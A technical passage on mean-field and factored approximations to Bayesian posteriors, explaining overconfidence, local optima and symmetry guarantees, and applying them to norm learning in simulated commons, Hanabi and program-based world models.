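| 2 | 0.544 | 0.623 | 0.780 | 0.397 |
| 3 | 0.554 | 0.713 | 0.976 | 0.226 |
| 10 | 0.556 | 0.895 | 1.000 | 0.200 |
| Limit | 0.556 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

If the newcomer updates B first, the last two columns swap. The evidence favours neither rule, so the order of the updates alone determines which one the newcomer believes.

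After two sightings there is still a symmetric solution, with both rules at 0.596, but it is unstable. If A rises to 0.606, the next update lowers B to 0.585, which then raises A to 0.607, and each pass moves the two probabilities further apart. In general, a small change in one rule's probability changes the other's by n × ln 9 × a(1 − a) times as much, in the opposite direction. At the symmetric solution this factor is 0.54 after one sighting, so small changes die out, but 1.06 after two, so they grow.

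This comes from the direction of the divergence. KL(q‖p) penalises q much more for giving probability to what p nearly rules out than for missing what p allows. After many sightings, "neither" is almost impossible. A product gives it zero probability only if it is certain of at least one rule. If it is certain of A, the best value for B is the true probability of B given A, which is 0.2.

This product is the exact posterior conditional on A, and its divergence from the full posterior is −log P(A | D), here −log 0.556 or 0.59 nats. The divergence from committing to one explanation is therefore limited, and depends only on how probable that explanation was. The symmetric solution has a divergence of 0.14 nats after one sighting, 0.47 after two and 0.73 after three. It can give "neither" zero probability only by becoming certain of both rules, which would make the divergence 2.2 nats.

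The probabilities from such a fit therefore need careful interpretation. After three sightings the newcomer reports 98 per cent confidence in A, but only 55 per cent of the groups that would produce this evidence have rule A. The 98 per cent is closer to the probability of A if one has already decided to explain the evidence by A.

The same belief does well on other questions. It gives a probability of 0.76 that exactly one rule holds, compared with the true value of 0.89 and 0.49 from the product of the true marginals. It gives a probability of 0.885 that the next hungry resident will walk past the apple, compared with the exact prediction of 0.898 and 0.741 from the product of the true marginals. This fits Blei and colleagues' report that variational methods often predict new data well even though they understate the uncertainty about what produced the data.

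Picking one explanation can be harmless. Blei and colleagues give the example of sorting data into clusters, where the posterior has many equivalent peaks because swapping the names of two clusters changes nothing of substance, so one peak is enough. But rules A and B differ in substance, so the newcomer needs to know which one it is.

A learner who keeps the old observations can reverse an earlier conclusion. Suppose that after three sightings of E the newcomer sees the full tree, which is evidence for B alone, and resumes the updates from A at 0.976 and B at 0.226. The probability of B rises, which weakens the case for A, and the fit moves to the other solution, with A at 0.202 and B at 0.998. The exact values are 0.265 and 0.918, so the newcomer now favors the right rule but is again too confident.

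This recovery isn't guaranteed. After twenty sightings of E instead of three, the updates stop with A still almost certain and B at only 0.692. Coordinate ascent finds a *local optimum*, a solution that no change to a single factor can improve, but a much better one may exist. Blei and colleagues ran it from ten random starting points on a clustering problem and reached ten different values of the ELBO.

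Dorling's example of the moon shows how bad a local optimum can be. The observation has probability zero if Newton's theory T and the auxiliary assumption H are both true, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. If the learner updates T first, while H still has probability 0.6, the probability of T falls to zero and stays there, and H ends up with probability 0.029. If the learner updates H first, the probability of H falls to zero and T stays at 0.9, close to the exact posteriors of 0.003 for H and 0.897 for T.

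Comparing the ELBOs would pick out the second solution in this case, because its ELBO is 2.27 nats higher. It wouldn't help with A and B, whose two solutions have exactly the same ELBO. A richer family of beliefs, such as a mixture of two products, could represent both explanations at once. *Dynamics of coordinate ascent variational inference* (2020) notes that a more flexible family tightens the bound but makes the optimisation harder.

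### Bell-shaped posteriors

With continuous quantities the mean-field approximation can be overconfident even when the posterior has a single peak. The case that is easiest to solve completely is a Gaussian posterior with mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ. Let q be a product of Gaussians with means νᵢ and variances ψᵢ. For n components,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \tfrac12\Big[(\nu-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\nu-\mu) + \sum_i \big(\psi_i(\Sigma^{-1})_{ii} - \log \psi_i\big) + \log|\Sigma| - n\Big]$$

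The means appear only in the first term, which is zero when ν = μ and positive otherwise. So the fitted means are exact. Each variance appears in its own term of the sum, and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\psi_i = \frac{1}{(\Sigma^{-1})_{ii}}$$

ψᵢ is the variance that component i would have if the learner knew the values of all the others. Knowing them never increases the variance of a Gaussian quantity, so ψᵢ is never larger than the true variance Σᵢᵢ. Margossian and Saul (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, prove this for any number of components and show that at least one variance is too small whenever any two components are correlated.

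Take two components with variance 1 and correlation 0.9:

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.9 \\ -0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each diagonal entry of the inverse is 1/0.19, so each fitted variance is 0.19 instead of 1. The standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.44. The learner's 95 per cent interval for the quantity actually contains it with about 61 per cent probability.

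The fitted belief is overconfident about each component, but not about every quantity computed from them. The sum of the two components has a true variance of 3.8, and the fitted belief gives 0.38, a tenth of the true value. But their difference has a true variance of only 0.2, because the two tend to move together, and the fitted belief again gives 0.38, nearly twice the true value.

The overall spread of the belief can be nearly right even when every individual variance is badly wrong. Margossian and Saul measure the overall spread by entropy and show that

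$$H(p) - H(q) = \tfrac12\sum_i \log\frac{\Sigma_{ii}}{\psi_i} \;-\; \tfrac12\log\frac{1}{|C|}$$

where C is the correlation matrix of p and |C| its determinant. The first term is the *shrinkage*, the entropy that q loses because its variances are too small. The second is the *delinkage*, the entropy that q gains because it ignores the correlations. Neither is ever negative. Their difference is exactly the KL(q‖p) that the fit minimises, so q never has more entropy than p, but the two terms can nearly cancel.

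They do so when every pair of components has the same correlation ε. For components with variance 1, the fitted variance is

$$\psi_i = (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{1+(n-1)\varepsilon}{1+(n-2)\varepsilon}$$

With ε = 0.9 this gives:

| Number of components | Fitted variance (true value 1) | Entropy gap per component (nats) | Total entropy gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.190 | 0.415 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.111 | 0.173 | 1.73 |
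| 100 | 0.101 | 0.029 | 2.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.004 | 4.05 |

As n grows, the gap per component vanishes while every variance is too small by a factor of 1 − ε.

To see how both can be true, suppose the newcomer is estimating the usual fine for an offence in each of 100 villages. Each fine is the sum of a regional level, with variance 0.9, and the village's own deviation, with variance 0.1. The mean-field belief gives each village's fine a variance of about 0.1, as if the newcomer already knew the regional level. This is a small mistake in entropy terms, because the belief is roughly right about the 99 independent differences among the villages and wrong only about the level they share. But for any single village, that shared level accounts for nine-tenths of the uncertainty.

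Minimising KL(p‖q) would reverse the result, giving every village the correct variance of 1 but greatly overstating the entropy, by about 1.1 nats per village, because it treats 100 closely related fines as unrelated. Physicists often need the entropy, so they have reason to prefer the mean-field product, but a learner who wants to know about one component has no such reason.

When the target distribution isn't Gaussian, some of the fitted variances can be too large. Margossian and Saul fitted factored Gaussians to six non-Gaussian distributions, five of them posteriors from applied statistics. The fitted variances were too small on average in all six, but some were too large in a model of education data. The sixth distribution was a mixture of two well-separated peaks. The fit collapsed onto one peak, much as it settles on one rule after repeated sightings of E. In such a mixture, the farther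 apart the peaks are, the more the fit understates the variance, without limit.

### What symmetry protects

The means are exact in the Gaussian case because the posterior is symmetric, and they can be exact for other symmetric posteriors too. A distribution is *even-symmetric* about a point μ if μ + z and μ − z always have the same density. In *Variational Inference in Location-Scale Families*, Margossian and Saul (2025) prove that if p is even-symmetric about μ and the learner fits it with a symmetric distribution q whose centre can move, the slope of KL(q‖p) with respect to that centre is zero at μ. This is because the contributions to the slope from each pair of mirror-image points cancel.

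The theorem also assumes that log p is concave, meaning that it never curves upwards, and strictly concave somewhere, so that the only flat point is the minimum. The fitted mean is then exactly right, even if q is a product and p isn't, or if extreme values are much more common under p than under q. In one example, a factored Gaussian exactly matches the mean of a heavy-tailed distribution whose two components have a correlation of 0.9.

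Margossian and Saul give an example without concavity, in which they fit a single bell curve of fixed width to an equal mixture of two that is symmetric about zero. When the peaks are at −1 and 1, the best fit is centred at zero. When they are at −10 and 10, the divergence is still flat at zero, but zero is now a local maximum, and the best fit is centred on one of the peaks. The symmetric solution for A and B loses its stability in the same way after the second sighting.

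The second theorem covers *elliptical* symmetry, where the contours of p are ellipses of the same shape and orientation around one centre. In that case the fit also recovers all the correlations, even if it gets the variances wrong. But this requires a q that can represent correlations, so it doesn't help a learner with a factored belief.

Real posteriors are rarely perfectly symmetric. Margossian and Saul fitted Gaussians that could represent correlations to eight distributions. They measured the error in each mean relative to the larger of the standard deviation and the mean itself. The error tended to grow with the asymmetry, though not strictly. One model appeared in two versions, which described the same education data using different components. The average error was 0.68 for the version with the far more asymmetric posterior and 0.004 for the other. A good choice of components can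 remove most of the problem, as with the populations of Wales and the USA.

If a distribution is symmetric in only some directions, only some of the fitted means can be relied on. One of the eight distributions was crescent-shaped, with mirror symmetry from left to right but not from top to bottom. The fit got the horizontal mean right but the vertical mean wrong. *Generalized Guarantees for Variational Inference* (2025) formally defines this kind of partial symmetry.

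Marks, Paccagnan and van der Wilk (2026), in *Symmetry Guarantees Statistic Recovery in Variational Inference*, explain these results with a single theorem. It applies to any *statistic*, meaning any summary of a distribution, such as its mean, and to any group of transformations, such as reflections or rotations. There are three conditions:

1. The transformations leave the target p unchanged.
2. They turn every member of the approximating family into another member of the family.
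3. If two distributions have the same value of the statistic, they still have the same value as each other after any of the transformations.

If the divergence also has a unique minimiser, then the transformations leave both the statistic of p and the statistic of the best fit unchanged. When only one value is left unchanged, the two statistics must be equal. For example, a reflection about μ leaves only a mean of μ unchanged, so the best fit has the same mean as p. The theorem covers a broad class of divergences, including both directions of KL.

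The proof relies on the best fit being unique. Applying a symmetry of p to a best fit produces a member of the family that fits p equally well. If there is only one best fit, the symmetry must leave it unchanged, so the best fit shares the symmetry of p.

The theorem also applies to the running example. Swapping A and B leaves the posterior unchanged and turns every product into another product. If the statistic is the pair of marginals, the swap leaves it unchanged only when its two entries are equal. After one sighting the best product is unique, so it must give the two rules equal probabilities. But the theorem doesn't determine the shared value, and 0.454 is slightly off. After two or more sightings there are two best products, which the swap turns into each other, and neither gives the rules equal probabilities.

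Marks and colleagues construct a similar failure on the surface of a sphere. Their target is symmetric around an axis, and the approximating family consists of single bumps of fixed width. Up to a threshold in the shape of the target, the best bump is centred on the axis. Beyond it, the best positions form a circle around the axis, and no single one of them shows where the axis is. The three conditions hold on both sides of the threshold, so the failure arises because the best bump is no longer unique. The conditions are sufficient but not always necessary, and Marks and colleagues leave open what happens when a target is only approximately symmetric.

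### More data, same overconfidence

It might seem that enough data would make all this irrelevant. For estimates it often does, but for the uncertainty around them it doesn't.

By the classical *Bernstein–von Mises theorem*, the exact posterior over a fixed number of continuous unknowns approaches a Gaussian as the number of observations N grows, under fairly general conditions. This Gaussian is centred close to the true values, and its variances shrink in proportion to 1/N. Wang and Blei (2017), in *Frequentist Consistency of Variational Bayes*, prove a counterpart for mean-field beliefs. The fitted belief also concentrates on the true values and approaches a Gaussian. In models where no observation has hidden variables of its own, that Gaussian has the same centre as the exact posterior.

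The estimates converge because, in the limit, the posterior puts all its probability on a single point, and a belief that is certain of every component is a product. Restricting q to products therefore does not exclude the limiting posterior.

Wang and Blei show that the limiting mean-field Gaussian keeps only the diagonal of the inverse covariance matrix, so its variances are again 1/(Σ⁻¹)ᵢᵢ. (They write in their introduction that the method recovers the marginal variances, but by their own lemma it matches the diagonal of the inverse, which gives smaller variances unless the components are uncorrelated.) More data scale down the whole covariance matrix without changing the correlations, so the fitted variance remains too small by the same proportion.

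For example, the newcomer might want to estimate how much an onlooker and a festival each affect the number of apples a resident leaves on a tree. If onlookers turn up mostly on festival days, the data determine the combined effect well, but not how much is due to each. Suppose this gives the two estimates a correlation of −0.9.

| Observations | True standard deviation | Mean-field standard deviation | Real coverage of a "95 per cent" interval |
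|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.044 | 61 per cent |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.0044 | 61 per cent |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.00044 | 61 per cent |

The table is scaled so that the true variance is 1/N. The estimates become arbitrarily accurate, but the newcomer never gets better at judging how accurate they are. Watching more residents on ordinary days with onlookers would help because it would reduce the correlation.

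Wang and Titterington (2005) raised the problem earlier in *Inadequacy of interval estimates corresponding to variational Bayesian approximations*. *Frequentist Asymptotics of Variational Laplace* (2025) credits them with noticing that the fitted covariance is often narrower than the one the exact posterior approaches. *Statistical Inference in Mean-Field Variational Bayes* (2019) attributes the overly small variances to ignoring the dependence among the components. *Variational Bernstein-von Mises theorem with increasing parameter dimension* (2025) reports that the problem persists when the number of components grows with the data. Methods such as the one in *Bend to Mend* (2025) try to recalibrate the intervals afterwards.

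The estimates converge to the true values only if the data can distinguish those values from all others. The newcomer who sees only E lacks such data. If the newcomer also saw enough evidence about each rule separately, the exact posterior would concentrate on one joint hypothesis, and a product could represent it perfectly.

Hidden variables can also prevent convergence. Wang and Blei allow each observation to have its own hidden variable, so the number of these variables grows with the data, and errors in handling them may not average out. Their theorem shows that the belief ends up near the truth, provided that a simpler estimate, which approximates the hidden variables but treats the other unknowns as fixed numbers, converges to the truth. They verify this condition for several common models.

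In linear state space models, a hidden state changes over time and the learner sees only noisy measurements of it. Wang and Titterington (2004) prove in *Lack of consistency of mean field and variational Bayes approximations* that the mean-field estimate for these models converges to the truth if the noise is small enough, but that in general it may not. Wang (2012), in *Convergence and asymptotic normality of variational Bayesian approximations*, first published in 2004, considers beliefs that also treat the hidden states as independent of each other. For certain models of this kind, the estimates converge if the proportion of missing values tends to zero.

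## Updating each component as if it were the only one

Projection and the mean-field approximation both update a component by averaging over the learner's beliefs about all the others. The single-component update skips the average. The learner fixes every other component at a default value, usually "does not hold", and applies Bayes' rule to the one that remains:

$$q_i^{\text{new}}(h_i) \;\propto\; q_i(h_i)\,P(E \mid h_i,\, d_{-i})$$

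Here d₋ᵢ stands for the default values of all the components except i. For yes/no rules with "does not hold" as the default, this multiplies the odds on rule i by

$$\frac{P(E \mid \text{only rule } i \text{ holds})}{P(E \mid \text{no rule holds})}$$

This update takes less computation than any other. With 68 rules, the learner needs 69 likelihoods per observation, one for each rule alone and one for no rules. Under projection, the average for a single rule can run over 2^67 combinations of the other rules. The saving matters most when each likelihood is slow to compute, for example when the learner has to work out how people would plan under a given set of rules. The update also has no convergence problems, and the order of the evidence doesn't matter because each observation multiplies the odds by a fixed number.

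The default matters only when the observation couples the components. Otherwise, the likelihood splits into one factor per component, the factors for the other components cancel, and the update is exact.

### Full credit for every explanation

In the running example, E has probability 0.9 if A is the only rule that holds and 0.1 if neither rule holds, so each observation of E multiplies the odds on A by nine. The same is true of B.

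| Times E was seen | True marginal of each rule | Projection | Single-component update | True probability of both | Probability of both under single-component update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.464 | 0.464 | 0.692 | 0.093 | 0.479 |
| 2 | 0.544 | 0.623 | 0.953 | 0.109 | 0.908 |
| 3 | 0.554 | 0.713 | 0.995 | 0.111 | 0.989 |

Projection also ends in certainty about both rules, but it takes far longer.

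After one sighting, the learner's odds for A are 2.25, which is the ratio of "A only" to "neither" in the true posterior (0.371 to 0.165). These odds are correct for someone who knows that the other rule doesn't hold, but the learner treats them as the odds that A holds at all. The same reasoning gives each rule a probability of 0.692. The learner then multiplies the two probabilities and gives "both" a probability of 0.479, although each factor assumes that the other rule doesn't hold.

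The update would be exact, with the other three likelihoods unchanged, only if E had a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 8.1 when both rules hold, which is impossible.

The learner makes a different error if it assumes by default that the other rule *does* hold. E then has probability 0.9 with or without A, so the probability of A stays at 0.2 however often the learner sees E.

When the default is "does not hold", the update also misses evidence for rules that work only in combination. The basket of apples on the river cleaner's doorstep was likely only if two rules held together. Either rule alone makes the basket no more likely than neither does, so the update leaves each rule's probability at 0.2. The true marginals are 0.394 after one basket and 0.810 after two.

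Evidence against the rules leads to a much smaller error. If the hungry resident takes the last apple, the update lowers the probability of each rule to 0.027, and the exact value is 0.033. The default is close to the truth in this case because the other rule probably doesn't hold.

### One norm at a time

*A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016) gives a clear example of this update. A newcomer watches agents travel through a network of places and sometimes sees others sanction them. For each candidate norm, such as "never visit this place", the newcomer tracks the odds of that norm against the hypothesis that there are no norms.

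These odds are sound as a comparison of two joint hypotheses. Cranefield and colleagues leave sets of norms for later work, but they note that norms can duplicate each other. For example, if only two routes lead to a destination, a ban on one has the same effect as a duty to take the other. They suggest finding the norms with the highest individual odds before considering which sets to add.

That is a reasonable way to draw up a shortlist, but even the ranking can be wrong. After three sightings of E, the update gives B a probability of 0.995. It would give 0.692 to a rule with a single sighting of its own, like those in the garden and by the full tree, and so rank that rule below B. The rule should rank above B, because 0.692 is exact for it and the true probability of B is 0.554.

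### Norms in a simulated commons

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also let agents act on such beliefs. They adapted Melting Pot, DeepMind's collection of multi-agent test environments, to create a commons where agents receive a reward of 1 for each apple they eat and lose 0.01 for each action. Apples grow back faster when other apples surround them and more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Each agent has its own territory and one of three visible roles: cleaner, farmer or egalitarian.

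The norms are either prohibitions or obligations. A prohibition always applies. For example, one bans moving onto a cell that holds an apple in someone else's territory. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a time limit. For example, a cleaner who finds the river more than 30 per cent dirty must clean it within 20 steps.

Combining conditions and numerical thresholds gives 31 candidate prohibitions and 37 candidate obligations, many of which overlap. About 20 of the prohibitions would forbid taking a lone apple on someone else's land, so an agent that leaves such an apple provides some evidence for each of them. This case has the same structure as the running example, but with about 20 possible causes instead of two.

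The learner updates its beliefs as follows:

1. Each norm starts with probability 0.05, and the belief about a whole set of norms is a product of the individual probabilities.
2. For each norm, the learner calculates how valuable each action would be to another agent if that norm were the only one in force. These *Q-values* measure expected long-run reward, with a penalty of 1 for violating a prohibition.
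3. The learner assumes that agents choose action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(a)), a *Boltzmann distribution*. Better actions are more likely, but agents sometimes choose worse ones.
4. The learner multiplies the norm's current probability by the probability of the actions it observed, then normalises.

The learner simulates sequences of up to 20 steps to get the Q-values. The planner normally pursues apples while respecting prohibitions. When something triggers an obligation, the planner switches to that obligation's goal.

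As a simplified example, suppose taking the lone apple is worth 1 and walking past is worth 0.5. Without a norm, an agent walks past with probability 0.378. A norm against taking the apple lowers the value of taking it to 0 and raises the probability of walking past to 0.622. Each observation of an agent walking past therefore multiplies the odds on the norm by 1.65, so twelve of them raise its probability from 0.05 to 0.955.

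If two candidate norms forbid taking this apple, the single-component update raises the probability of each to 0.955. The exact probability of each is 0.695, even if an agent that breaks both norms incurs both penalties. Additive penalties don't make the likelihood split into a separate factor for each norm, because the Boltzmann probabilities still have to add up to 1.

Step 4 also needs the probability of the same actions if the norm does not hold. Neither the paper nor its appendix defines this alternative. The norms' probabilities can't be required to sum to 1, since the learner often assigns 0.95 or more to several norms at once. The natural reading is that the alternative is no norms at all, as in the work of Cranefield and colleagues. An alternative that included the norms already learned would raise a redundant norm's probability less.

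The assumption that a norm is the only one in force is also improbable under the prior. With 68 independent norms, each with prior probability 0.05, the learner should expect 3.4 of them to hold. The probability that none of the other 67 holds is 3 per cent.

Agents can act on their beliefs in two ways. Under *thresholding*, an agent obeys every norm whose probability is at least 0.95. Under *sampling*, it draws a set of norms at random according to its beliefs, obeys that set for 10 or 15 steps, and draws again. Sampling makes agents try out norms they are unsure about.

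### High recall, low precision

In the main experiment, one learner watched three experienced agents, one in each role, for 300 steps. There were 13 runs per condition. When the experienced agents followed five norms, the learner learned most of them in that time. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan contrast this with the millions of steps that learners need when they adapt their habits by trial and error.

The exception was the farmer's obligation to pay the cleaner, to which the learner gave an average probability of only 0.4 at the end. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to hand over the apples and often failed, which the learner took as evidence against the obligation. This error comes from misjudging how hard the norm is to follow, not from treating norms separately.

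*Recall* is the share of the active norms that the learner acquired, and *precision* is the share of the acquired norms that were active. The last two columns of the table are rough estimates from these averages.

| Share of the episode | Recall | Precision | Active norms acquired | False norms acquired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent | 0.25 | 0.47 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 50 per cent | 0.57 | 0.43 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
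| 75 per cent | 0.79 | 0.34 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| 100 per cent | 0.83 | 0.32 | 4.2 | 8.8 |

By the end, about two-thirds of the norms the learner had acquired were false. The second half of the episode added roughly one active norm and five false ones, so more evidence of the same kind made the belief worse in this respect, much as repeated sightings of E do.

A false norm can become probable with little support. For its probability to rise from 0.05 to 0.95, its odds have to grow by a factor of 361. Three agents take 900 actions in 300 steps, so the norm reaches 0.95 if it predicts each action 0.7 per cent better, on average, than its alternative.

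Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan inspected the runs and offer two explanations. One is that the learner mistook regularities for norms. For instance, it inferred that nobody may move when the river is more than 55 per cent dirty, but the river never got that dirty because agents cleaned it regularly. The other is that the learner acquired norms that overlap logically, such as the same rule with several dirt thresholds. They attribute this overlap to the factored belief, which prevents overlapping norms from explaining one another away.

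The experiment doesn't show how much each explanation contributes. The two explanations partly overlap, since the obligation to clean the river would account for the missing dirt. A learner that considered both norms together could have attributed the evidence to the obligation and left the probability of the ban on moving close to its prior. So the example of a mistaken regularity may itself be a failure of explaining away.

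The same rough calculation gives about nine false norms with one active norm, eleven or twelve with two to four, and nine with five. If the false norms were mostly variants of the active ones, their number should rise steeply with the number of active norms. The lack of such a rise suggests that many of them come from regularities that are present whichever norms are in force, although false norms can also overlap with each other.

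A condition with no active norms could have helped, because no false norm learned in it could be a variant of an active one. But the reported precision and recall are both zero in that condition, and they would be zero whether the learner had acquired one false norm or thirty.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan didn't compute an exact posterior to compare with their results. Doing so is infeasible for 68 norms but feasible for 12, which have only 4,096 combinations. If exact updating used the same observations and the same model of how agents choose, any false norms that disappeared would be due to the single-component update, while any that remained would be due to the prior, the model of how agents choose or a lack of evidence.

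Two further experiments used sampling. In one, six agents had limited lifespans, and a newcomer with little belief in any norm replaced each agent that died. The group passed on a prohibition against taking too many apples even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but it lost its obligations even when they lived for 600 steps, possibly because agents drew new norms every ten steps and often abandoned an obligation halfway, which left others less to learn from.

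In the other experiment, three learners started with no experienced agents to watch. They converged on shared norms, many of which served no purpose, such as a ban on moving while facing east. Three norms tied as the most common: an obligation on egalitarians to clean the river when it is more than 30 per cent dirty, a ban on moving when it is more than 55 per cent dirty, and a ban on moving when it is more than 60 per cent dirty. The 55 per cent ban entails the 60 per cent ban, so a group with both needs only the first.

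### Hanabi, where averaging is affordable

Storing a belief as a product of marginals doesn't require updating each component as if it were the only one. *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2018) describes a system for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, can give each other only limited hints, and have to play cards in the right order. The two-player game has about 6 × 10^13 possible pairs of opening hands, so the system stores one probability distribution for each card position.

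When a player acts, the system samples complete hands from its current belief. For each card that might be in a given position, it takes the samples with that card there and calculates how often the player's known strategy would have led to the observed action. This frequency estimates projection's averaged likelihood, using 3,000 sampled hands in training and 20,000 in the final test. A single-component update would be awkward here because the other positions have no natural default card.

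The cards are also dependent before anyone acts, since the deck has only one red 5. Foerster and colleagues correct for this at each position by repeatedly subtracting the expected number of copies of each card in the other positions from that card's count. If the other positions hold the red 5 with total probability 0.7, only 0.3 of a red 5 remains for this one. The correction restores some of the dependence that a plain product leaves out.

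The system averaged 24.17 points out of 25 over 100,000 games, compared with 23.92 for the best neural network that used only hints and card counts. Its beliefs about individual cards had about 40 per cent less uncertainty than those based on hints and counts alone, measured against the cards actually held. This measurement covers only the marginals, not how well the system judged combinations of cards.

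The conventions the system learned may have helped. A hint about red or yellow came to mean that the other player's newest card was playable, and the other player then played it over 80 per cent of the time. A message about one card creates little coupling between cards, so a factored belief loses little information by ignoring that coupling.

### World models made of many small programs

Some recent systems learn how an environment works by having a language model write many short programs. They learn differently from a system that updates a factored belief, although the set of programs looks like such a belief, with one component per program.

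Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, model Atari games with hundreds of programs, each of which encodes something like "a player who touches a skull dies". Program i gives a distribution pᵢ over the next observation o and has a weight θᵢ:

$$p(o) \;\propto\; \prod_i p_i(o)^{\theta_i}$$

The system sets all the weights together to make the observed play as probable as possible, then deletes programs with low weights. It uses none of the three updates, and a program's weight is not the probability that the program is true.

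Fitting the weights jointly prevents double counting. Suppose two programs are copies of each other, and each gives probability 0.9 to an outcome that happens 90 per cent of the time. If each weight were fitted separately, both would be 1, and the programs together would predict the outcome with probability 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or 0.988. A joint fit makes the two weights add up to 1 and predicts 0.9. It doesn't determine how the weight is split between the copies, but every split gives the same prediction.

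On random frames from the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the model predicted the next observation correctly 31 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for WorldCoder, a system that writes a single program. Piriyakulkij and colleagues assume that the features of the next observation are independent given the history, but they do not assume this of the programs.

*One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) uses programs with preconditions, called laws. Each law predicts only the attributes it governs, and an observation affects only the weights of laws that made a prediction about it. If two groups of laws never predict the same attribute at the same time, the likelihood factors into one term for each group, so fitting the groups separately is exact. When laws make competing predictions, a joint fit divides the credit among them.

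Khan and colleagues tested this in a survival game by asking models to pick the true next state from 7 to 11 candidates. The same laws served in all three versions:

| How the weights were set | True state ranked first |
|---|---|
| No fitting | 13.0 per cent |
| PoE-World's method | 10.8 per cent |
| Only the laws relevant to each observation | 18.7 per cent |

Random guessing scored 8.5 per cent. The fitted weights improved the ranking but not the simulation. The states the model generated were about as far from the real ones with fitted weights as without them.

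The learner in *Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025) keeps 20 complete theories of a video game, out of more than 10^20 possible ones, instead of factoring the belief. It revises them one rule at a time, which resembles a single-component update, but it accepts or rejects each change by comparing the whole theory before and after. A redundant rule therefore gets no credit for what the rest of the theory already explains. However, 20 theories can cover only a tiny part of the space.

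*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) combines separate counts with a jointly written program. For each combination of object type, action and context, the system counts the effects it has observed, starting from a uniform prior. This is learning by counting, as with the tables for the apple tree, so each update is exact if these groups are independent in the prior and the contexts include everything relevant. The environments are deterministic, so if a group contains different effects, its context is missing something, and the system looks for a distinction that separates those effects.

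The counts guide exploration, and a program makes the predictions. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games without instructions, removing the counts lowered the system's score with the language model Claude Opus 4.8 from 78.4 to 58.2 per cent. In the nine games where the two versions completed different numbers of levels, the version with counts discovered 920 distinct effects and the version without them discovered 449.

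Courtis and colleagues also used the same evidence from one game to compare different ways of organising the program's rules. Programs that had to assign every rule to a single type of object were the worst at predicting new transitions, because many effects depended on several objects at once. The best programs stored a separate state for each object but computed interactions jointly.

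## Many components with weak ties

After one observation of E, the probability of B depends heavily on A. In other posteriors, each component depends only weakly on hundreds of others. A factored belief can then become more accurate as the number of components grows, because the many small influences on each component add up to a nearly constant total.

Suppose each of n villages may have the rule about taking shoes off indoors. Let xᵢ be 1 if village i has the rule and −1 if it doesn't, and let the newcomer's posterior be

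$$p(x) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} A_{ij}\,x_i x_j\Big)$$

Aᵢⱼ is the strength of the tie between villages i and j. If it is positive, the two villages tend to agree. Given all the other villages, the log odds that village i has the rule are 2 Σⱼ Aᵢⱼxⱼ, so they depend on the other villages only through this sum.

If every tie is 0.4/n, the sum is 0.4 times the average of the other villages' values. With 1,000 villages, that average is usually close to zero. Learning the status of the other 999 typically moves the probability for the last village from 0.5 to only about 0.508 or 0.492.

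Now suppose the ties are 0.4/√n, with a random sign for each pair. With 1,000 villages, each tie is still only 0.013, but the sum is typically about 0.4 in size, so learning about the other villages moves the probability to about 0.69 or 0.31.

The difference appears in the squares of the ties. The table lists the sum of these squares over all pairs, counting each pair twice, and the divergence of the best product q. The figures for random signs are approximate.

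| Villages | Squared ties, 0.4/n | KL(q‖p), nats | Squared ties, ±0.4/√n | KL(q‖p), nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.046 | 1.4 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.054 | 16 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 0.055 | 160 | 40 |

The total error levels off as n grows when the ties are 0.4/n, so the error per village approaches zero, but when they are 0.4/√n each village adds 0.04 nats. For ties this weak, the divergence is roughly a quarter of the sum of squares. In both cases the best product gives every village its true marginal of 0.5, so it is also the product of marginals. The forward divergence, which is the total correlation, behaves similarly. For 1,000 villages it is 0.078 nats with ties of 0.4/n and 40 nats with ties of 0.4/√n.

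The number of other components that share the influence matters, as well as its size. Suppose 1,000 villages stand in a line and each has a tie of 0.2 to each of its two neighbours. The ties to a village again add up to at most 0.4, but the best product now has a divergence of about 20 nats, because two neighbours are too few for their influences to average out.

### Conditions on the ties

The first general theorem came from work on rare events in random graphs. In *Nonlinear large deviations*, Chatterjee and Dembo (2014) consider n yes/no components with p(x) proportional to exp(f(x)) and bound the gap between the logarithm of the normalising sum and its mean-field approximation. For pairwise ties, this gap equals KL(q‖p) for the best product q.

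Their theorem requires limits on the first and second derivatives of f. It also requires the gradient of f, which lists the influence on each component, to have *low complexity*, meaning that the whole list can be described approximately with o(n) bits, a number that grows more slowly than n. When all ties are equal and of order 1/n, a single number, the average, describes every influence. For the villages in a line, the list depends on the status of nearly every village, so the condition fails.

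The proof sorts the joint hypotheses into groups with nearly the same list of influences. Within a group the influences are almost fixed, so the components behave almost independently. Using only the best group introduces an error of at most the logarithm of the number of groups, which is o(n). Several groups may be important, but a single product can describe only one of them, so *Multi-variate correlation and mixtures of product measures* (2018) describes the distribution itself as a mixture of products.

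A later paper, *Gaussian-width gradient complexity, reverse log-Sobolev inequalities and nonlinear large deviations* (2016), measures the complexity of the gradient differently. According to *A transportation approach to the mean-field approximation* (2019), this removed most of the need for smoothness assumptions.

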